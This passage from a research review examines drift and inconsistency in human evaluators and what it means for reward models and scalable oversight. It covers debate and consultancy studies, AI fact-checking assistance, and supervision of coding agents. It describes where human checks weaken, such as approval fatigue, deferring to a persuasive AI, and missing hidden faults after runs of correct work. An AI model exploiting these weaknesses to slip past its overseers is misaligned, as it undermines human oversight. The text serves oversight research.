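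Later training can enlarge the error. Here the difference in reward shifts by 0.12. If the penalty for departing from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their figures for illustration, and nobody has measured such a shift among people who compare AI outputs.

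### Reweight or drop suspect stretches

If the auditor knows the flip rate, it is possible to undo random flips without discarding anything:

true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

With 62% of labels favouring A and a flip rate of 30%, the corrected share is (0.62 − 0.30)/(1 − 2 × 0.30) = 80%. This result is sensitive to the flip rate. An estimate of 35% would raise the share to 90% and the log-odds from 1.39 to 2.20. With few gold items, giving the suspect stretch less weight is safer than trying to reverse its errors. Neither remedy works on a shift that all the evaluators share, since the remaining labels contain it too.

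Dropping whole evaluators is a blunter remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues tested it on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various prompts. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each evaluator and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the evaluator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of their ratings

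A value well below 1 means that the evaluator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. A value near 1 means that their ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent evaluators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. Their appendix implies smaller effects. The 13.19 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the evaluators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only half that, about 6.6 points.

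The majority labels come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five evaluators per prompt. Drawing all five from the consistent half, instead of from everybody, changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing them from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to combine both counts, and keeping only consistent evaluators changed about 11% of labels. Groups of five also disagree by chance, so an auditor who repeats the exercise should count how many labels change when the evaluators are split in half at random.

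### Noise or a minority view?

The filter mostly removes permissive evaluators, because more inconsistent evaluators tended to give lower average harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all evaluators equally gives too much weight to unstable, permissive judgements.

But the measure can also penalise a careful way of judging. Suppose two-fifths of the prompts in every theme ask for practical help with something dangerous, and one evaluator rates those prompts 90 and all the others 10. Their ratings vary as much within each theme as overall, so their inconsistency is about 1, even if they would give the same ratings a week later. A second evaluator rates everything about self-harm 90 and everything about privacy 30, without reading further. Their inconsistency is 0, so the filter would keep them and remove the first evaluator.

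Some of the inconsistency is real. Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's ratings of three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One evaluator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter is unlikely to exclude one demographic group. However, it could still exclude people with a minority view about harm, since they need not share an age or a religion.

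Hidden repeats would help show whether the evaluators the filter removes are unreliable or just hold a different view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each evaluator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that this would add 5% to 10% to the cost. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

The inconsistency measure also doesn't account for when each rating was given. If prompts come in random order, drift adds roughly the same variance within themes as across them. An evaluator with a variance of 300 within themes and 600 across them has an inconsistency of 0.5, and drift that adds 300 to both raises it to 0.67. An evaluator with clear views who became stricter at lunchtime therefore looks like one with weaker views. Comparing each person's early and late ratings would reveal the shift, and the auditor could then correct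 the ratings from one period and keep the evaluator.

### Retrain and see which conclusions move

The auditor should retrain the reward model on the original data, on the corrected data, and on the original data with randomly chosen stretches of the same total size removed. Each version needs several random seeds, because training runs on identical data can produce different results. If removing the suspect tenth of the data changes the preferred answer in 4% of test pairs, and removing a random tenth changes it in 3% to 5%, the suspect stretches had no more effect than random ones.

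Changes in decisions matter most. A team might check whether the same candidate model still wins, whether the reward model still scores long answers higher, and whether results on safety prompts hold. Dropping late judgements may also remove most of the data on whatever topics came last, so the random comparison should keep the same mix of topics.

The test pairs need labels from outside the suspect group, such as experts' verdicts. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, a test set from the same evaluators contains their shared bias, so a reward model that has learned the bias will score well. The auditor should also settle on the rule for dropping data before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting the rule until a favoured model wins.

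Static corrections can already improve accuracy substantially at this stage. Raj relabelled PRISM's comparisons using the personally calibrated rewards, then trained new language models on the relabelled data. Accuracy on comparisons by people who were not in the training data rose by 12.9 points for one base model, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 points for another in a single run. Raj's correction did not track change, so a dynamic correction should have to improve on these results too.

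### Does distressing work shift preferences?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a specific cause of shared drift. They suggest that evaluators under sustained psychological strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort, validate the user without conditions and put off practical advice. They derive five predictions:

1. The longer evaluators' exposure to such content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
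2. Models trained on these preferences show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose evaluators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. On prompts from distressed users, affected models offer more validation relative to advice or referrals.
5. On prompts at the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models offer support more often and give fewer formulaic refusals.

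The evidence for this hypothesis comes mainly from content moderation, where workers have faced violent material, high quotas and little support. Only the first prediction is directly about evaluators, and testing it requires companies' private records. The other four are about finished models, and those models may sound comforting because their developers wanted them to.

The proposed pilot study can't show whether strain changes people's choices either. It compares three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, but GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the new comparisons used in that model's training. The pilot can show whether the researchers' measures of comforting language work.

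The hypothesis loses support if evaluators' choices in the stored data stay stable over a session and over months, once the auditor has accounted for topic, model version and guideline changes. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because evaluators who see more distressing prompts are also judging different answers. A cleaner test would randomly assign volunteers to a distressing or a neutral batch and then give everyone the same ordinary comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such experiments need ethical review because they could harm participants.

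### A record to publish with the data

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a template for documenting how people labelled a dataset, includes an example in which a team releases its instructions, every individual response, and the month and year of each label. A month is too coarse to show fatigue, but minutes since the last break would show it without revealing when anybody was at work. A data collector could publish the following record, which uses invented figures.

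| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluators | 48 people under random codes; 11 left early, with the week each one left |
| Every judgement | Evaluator code, session number, position, minutes since the last break, seconds spent, side of the screen |
| Versions | Guidelines 1.0 in weeks 1–3 and 1.1 in weeks 4–6; the AI model behind each answer |
| Checks | Gold items, link items and hidden repeats, all marked |
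| Rejected labels | 2,140 labels in a separate file, with the reason for each rejection |
| Working conditions | Hourly pay, sessions of up to two hours, share of distressing items in each session |
| Audit result | Gold accuracy of 86% in week 1 and 84% in week 6, from 1,100 gold items each week; margin of error on the difference, 3 points |

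## What changing evaluators mean for scalable oversight

Researchers usually test an oversight method by comparing people's accuracy with it and without it. If the evaluators' judgement changes during the experiment, that change can cause part of the difference in accuracy. Such changes also matter in everyday use, where one person may supervise an AI agent for months and form habits that would not show up in a short experiment.

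### When practice looks like a better method

Suppose practice alone raises accuracy by six points between the first and second halves of a session, and AI assistance adds two. If everyone works unassisted first and assisted second, accuracy rises by eight points, and the researchers will credit all eight to the assistance. The remedy is to have half of the evaluators start with assistance:

| Group | First half | Second half | Assisted minus unassisted |
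|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted first | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| Assisted first | 72% | 76% | −4 |

The average of the last column is two points, the true effect. Averaging works only if practice helps both groups equally. If working with assistance also raises people's later unassisted accuracy by three points, the second group's difference becomes −7 and the average falls to 0.5. Comparing only the first halves, 70% against 72%, avoids this problem but uses half of the data. Researchers should also report accuracy by position in the session for each condition, since a gap that closes over time suggests that practice is replacing the assistance.

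In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people first judged claims about COVID-19 after questioning an AI consultant, which argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. Then 51 of them judged claims after a debate between two AI systems. Final accuracy was 60.0% after consultancy and 70.1% after debate. But the debate judges had already completed several consultancy sessions of about 11 minutes each, and the researchers had kept the people who engaged most thoughtfully.

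The judges also gave an answer before hearing from the AI, which provides a partial check. These initial answers were 61.4% accurate in the consultancy phase and 63.2% in the debate phase, so better knowledge of the subject probably explains only about two points of the ten-point gap. The judges may also have become better at questioning an AI system, which their initial answers wouldn't show. Comparing each returning judge's last consultancy sessions with their first debates would remove the selection effect and most of the practice effect.

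### Help that stops helping

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of AI help for human raters, is unusual because it measured change in raters' accuracy. People recruited online checked whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, in several waves. Unassisted raters got 75.1% of judgements right in the first wave and 82.7% in the last.

The assistant was an AI fact-checker that searched the web. On its own, it was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. The researchers used its verdicts where it was confident and human verdicts on the other 280 sentences, where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. In the second wave, separate groups of raters received different kinds of help or none. Seeing search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. The groups came from the same pool and worked in the same wave, so practice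 is unlikely to explain this gain.

By the last wave, unassisted raters were right 74.1% of the time on these sentences, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Raters would lose this much by copying the AI's verdict on a random 30% of items:

0.7 × 74.1% + 0.3 × 60.5% = 70.0%

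The weaker raters of the second wave would have lost only two points by copying at the same rate. Following an AI that is right 60% of the time does more harm as the evaluator improves.

Practice also complicates the study's main comparison. The combined AI and human verdicts were 89.3% accurate with unassisted raters and 91.3% accurate with raters who saw evidence. But the unassisted verdicts came from the first wave, while the assisted ones came from a later experiment that was open to people who had already taken part. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the higher figure. In the last wave, which tested both conditions together, accuracy was 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with assisted ones.

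The study compares whole waves and doesn't follow individuals, so learning may not explain all of the 7.6-point rise. Weaker raters may have left the pool, and some raters had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Comparing the people who took part in both waves would show how much individuals improved.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts from that study. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted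 the model's.

With this strategy, a person and a model can score higher together than either would alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. If the person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the others, together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%, nine points more than the model alone. If the model is right 98% of the time, that advantage shrinks to less than one point. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people worked this way, since they may have asked more about harder questions. On a reading test in the same study, the length of the conversation made no significant difference.

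In their main experiment, which ran for several weeks, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and researched it online for about 20 minutes. The researchers told them the AI was usually but not always right. Half the participants also received AI-generated questions to guide their research.

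Participants with this guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, about what they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. The guidance was also poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

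The published analyses track how confidence changes within a question, not how accuracy changes from the first question to the last. Overall accuracy could also miss a participant's shift from checking carefully to almost always deferring to the AI. An evaluator who is right on 85% of questions when the AI is right and 41% when it is wrong scores 74% overall, as does one who is right on 98% and 2% respectively.

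These data could reveal such a shift, because each participant answered the questions in a separate random order. Comparing everyone's first 12 questions with their last 12 would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about five points in overall accuracy. On the questions the AI got wrong, accuracy would have to change by about 11 points to give the same chance of detection.

The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), also reports a shorter experiment with 192 people who questioned GPT-3.5. Reading AI arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not more accurate overall. Each person answered only four questions, which is too few to show whether the benefit would last.

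### One debate per person

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided order effects by giving each participant a single case. Their experiments involved 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In the basic debate condition, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, people questioned one AI that argued for an assigned answer, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

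The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below chance, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only prompted everyone to guess again. The final scores differ by 8.9 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, given the group sizes implied by the percentages (about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy).

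Carro and colleagues also combined the judgements of several people after a debate. Equally weighted votes gave the right answer in 62.5% of groups, and votes weighted by confidence did so in 65.3%, apparently a difference of only two groups in 72. A system that uses the same judges repeatedly could instead weight each judge's vote by past accuracy. In this experiment each person judged only one debate, so there was no past accuracy to use, and the results can't show whether judges improve, tire or learn to recognise a debater's tricks.

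Debate studies that report accuracy by judging experience are hard to find. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) has suitable data, because 21 people each judged roughly the same number of cases under each method. The researchers found that these judges differed most from one another when a lone consultant argued for the wrong answer. If judges learn to distrust a persuasive consultant, experience should matter most in these cases.

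Measures of confidence can also hide learning. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90% sure, whichever method they used. Such a result combines judgements from different stages of a study. A judge who always reports 80% confidence, but is right 70% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second, would appear calibrated overall.

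### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Even a sincere and careful evaluator can give misleading feedback if they are mistaken about what the AI did. In an early experiment, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, their feedback is evidence that grasping the ball is good, not that hovering in front of it is.

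They describe behaviour as a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", each present to some degree:

actual value = sum over features of (actual strength × worth to the evaluator)

rating = sum over features of (believed strength × worth to the evaluator)

With the ratings and the believed strengths, an analyst can solve for what each feature is worth, then use the first formula to score what the AI really did. But if an evaluator believes two features always occur together and to the same degree, the analyst can work out only their combined worth. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

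In the model, the evaluator's belief is a fixed function of what they observe, so the same video always produces the same belief. Suppose an evaluator gives 10 points for a real grasp and nothing otherwise. At first, when they see a hand in front of the ball, they believe with strength 0.9 that it has grasped the ball, and they rate the video 9. After they have seen several side views, the strength falls to 0.2 and they rate the same video 2. An analyst who still assumes 0.9 would conclude that a grasp is now worth only 2/0.9 ≈ 2.2 points to them, mistaking the evaluator's improvement at spotting failures for a change in their values.

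An analyst who models both beliefs and values as changeable still can't tell from a rating which one changed. An evaluator who thinks a grasp is 20% likely and values it at 10 gives a rating of 2, and one who thinks it is 90% likely and values it at 2.2 also gives about 2. The analyst also needs videos that show the grasp clearly from every side, so that the evaluator's belief isn't in doubt. If the evaluator still rates these videos 10, their values haven't changed. Asking directly whether the hand grasped the ball would provide further evidence. These checks separate beliefs from values much as link items separate severity from quality.

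In principle, Lang and Forré's theory allows for evaluators whose judgement changes, since an "observation" could include everything the evaluator has seen before. But then hardly any two ratings would share an observation, and the analyst would need a rule for how beliefs change, such as a learning curve that depends on feedback. Lang and Forré suggest using adapted AI models to represent human beliefs. To capture changes during a task, such a model would need the evaluator's history as well as the current item. The proposal is theoretical, and they illustrate it with worked examples rather than experiments on people.

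### Experienced users of coding agents

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it originally asked the user before each action, but users could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's usage figures show that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while those with at least 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more of the agent's turns, which are the stretches of work it does before handing control back to the user. They interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the agent about ten times.

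One interpretation is that people supervise better with experience. They stop approving routine actions one by one and instead watch the agent's overall progress, stepping in when something goes wrong. Another is that they check less. Users who approve everything automatically can't refuse a bad action before it happens, so they can only interrupt the agent. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users are no more vigilant.

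We can work out what it would take for the switch in mode to explain the whole rise. Let m be the interruption rate with manual approval and a the rate with automatic approval, and suppose that neither changes with experience. If both modes have about the same number of turns per session, then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

The solution is m = 1% and a = 21%. A gap this large is possible, particularly if turns last longer with automatic approval. Anthropic could check it by publishing the interruption rate for each mode. If the gap is smaller, experienced users must also interrupt more within at least one mode or do different kinds of work.

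Some of the rise in automatic approval may also have little to do with vigilance. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic notes that people may be changing the default settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. Comparing new and experienced users also mixes changes in individual users with differences between users, because people who distrust the agent may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

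The following measurements would help to separate the two interpretations:

| Measurement | If supervision is better targeted | If checking is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty actions that users stop | Steady or rising with experience | Falling |
| What the agent was doing when interrupted | Mostly making, or about to make, a mistake | Often acceptable work, or the damage was already done |
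| Interruption rate with automatic approval | Rising with experience | Flat or falling |
| Faults that appear after the session | No more common | More common |

The same person might catch large mistakes sooner and miss more small ones. A developer could plant faulty actions in a test environment, where they would do no harm, and have experts look for real faults in a sample of finished sessions. Randomly assigning the approval mode would show whether automatic approval itself weakens checking.

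Approval rates can't show how well someone distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. Someone who approves 97% of requests without reading them has a sensitivity, d', of 0. Someone who approves 98% of the safe requests and 10% of the harmful ones also approves about 97% overall, but has a d' of about 3.3.

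Anthropic suggests such a high rate may be a sign of habit. It has made auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking for approval at every step, the default on several plans. It reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Usage data from before and after the change are not comparable, because a new user may now be in auto mode without ever having decided to trust the agent.

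### Attention after a run of correct work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents damages the abilities that supervision depends on. They describe falling attention, weaker awareness of what the agent is doing and a gradual loss of skill. Their position paper draws mostly on older research on automation, studies of other AI tools and users' own accounts, and presents no new measurements of people supervising agents over time.

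Mitchell and colleagues describe declines in supervisors' attention and skill, which need different models, one in which attention recovers after a break and one in which skills can be forgotten. They recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and taking steps to preserve their skills. Rotation should mainly help with attention, while regular work without the AI is more likely to maintain skill. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which careless approvals become training data, from which later agents learn that poor work is acceptable.

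*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested supervision directly by giving 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a fault that the automatic checks missed, and one that visibly failed the checks. The order varied between people, and participants saw their results after the first round.

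Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). This is evidence against a general decline over six tasks. But practice and feedback changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show which helped. Each person also did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so some may have guessed when to expect a hidden fault.

Visible failures may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the lower figure comes from only six people, and its 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 41%. A larger experiment could vary the number of correct solutions after a failure and plot detection against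 it.

Participants' confidence was a poor warning of missed faults. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the solutions whose hidden fault they had failed to fix. Confidence was more informative for Carro and colleagues' debate judges. Those with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A model of evaluators should therefore estimate how informative confidence is for each task before relying on it.

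People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden fault and missed the other, and they rated themselves on average 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Time looks like an even stronger signal, at 10.8 minutes for fixed faults and 5.8 for missed ones. But the longer time includes the repair itself, so a monitoring system would need to measure the time before the first correction.

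### What a dynamic evaluator model can add

In an oversight experiment, a dynamic model can estimate the effects of practice and assistance together:

log-odds(correct) = ability − difficulty + p × position + h × assisted + c × position × assisted

Here "assisted" is 1 if the evaluator has help and 0 if not, h is the benefit of that help at the start, and p is the effect of practice without it. A negative c means the benefit shrinks with experience, as it seems to have done at Google DeepMind. If h is 0.4 and c is −0.01 per item, the help stops being useful after 40 items and then does harm. The experiment must still vary the order of assisted and unassisted work, because if assistance always comes second, the model can't reliably separate its effect from the effect of practice.

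In regular use, an oversight system could use the same model to decide when to change the help an evaluator receives. A beginner who is right less often than the AI may benefit from seeing its verdicts, and the system could switch to showing only evidence as the evaluator improves. To track that improvement, it would need to withhold help on some items and check the evaluator's unaided judgements. The system could also use the model to schedule test items after a long run of correct work and to help decide how to route items or weight verdicts.

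All of this requires knowing the right answers for at least some items. In oversight experiments, researchers can get these answers by choosing questions that experts, or people with more information, have already answered. The Google DeepMind researchers expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI improves. If nobody knows whether an output is correct, a dynamic model can still detect that an evaluator has become slower, less consistent or more likely to agree with colleagues. But it can't determine from these changes whether the evaluator is right, because three judges who all accept the same false argument produce the same record as three who accept a true one.

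Debate is supposed to work without an answer key because true arguments should be easier to defend than false ones. To measure whether a particular judge gives true arguments that advantage, and still does after 200 debates, researchers need debates with known answers. They then have to assume that the result carries over to harder questions. Some answers become known later, when a program fails or a forecast comes due, and can serve as delayed gold items, but these mostly cover faults that eventually become visible.

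Evaluators can get better at detecting familiar faults while oversight gets worse. Suppose they practise on gold items containing familiar kinds of fault, and their detection rate for these faults rises from 70% to 90%. Meanwhile, a new version of the AI makes fewer of these faults, and their share of all its faults falls from 80% to 30%. If the evaluators can't detect any of the other faults, the share of all faults they catch falls from 0.8 × 70% = 56% to 0.3 × 90% = 27%. A dynamic model fitted to the gold items would still show a clear improvement.
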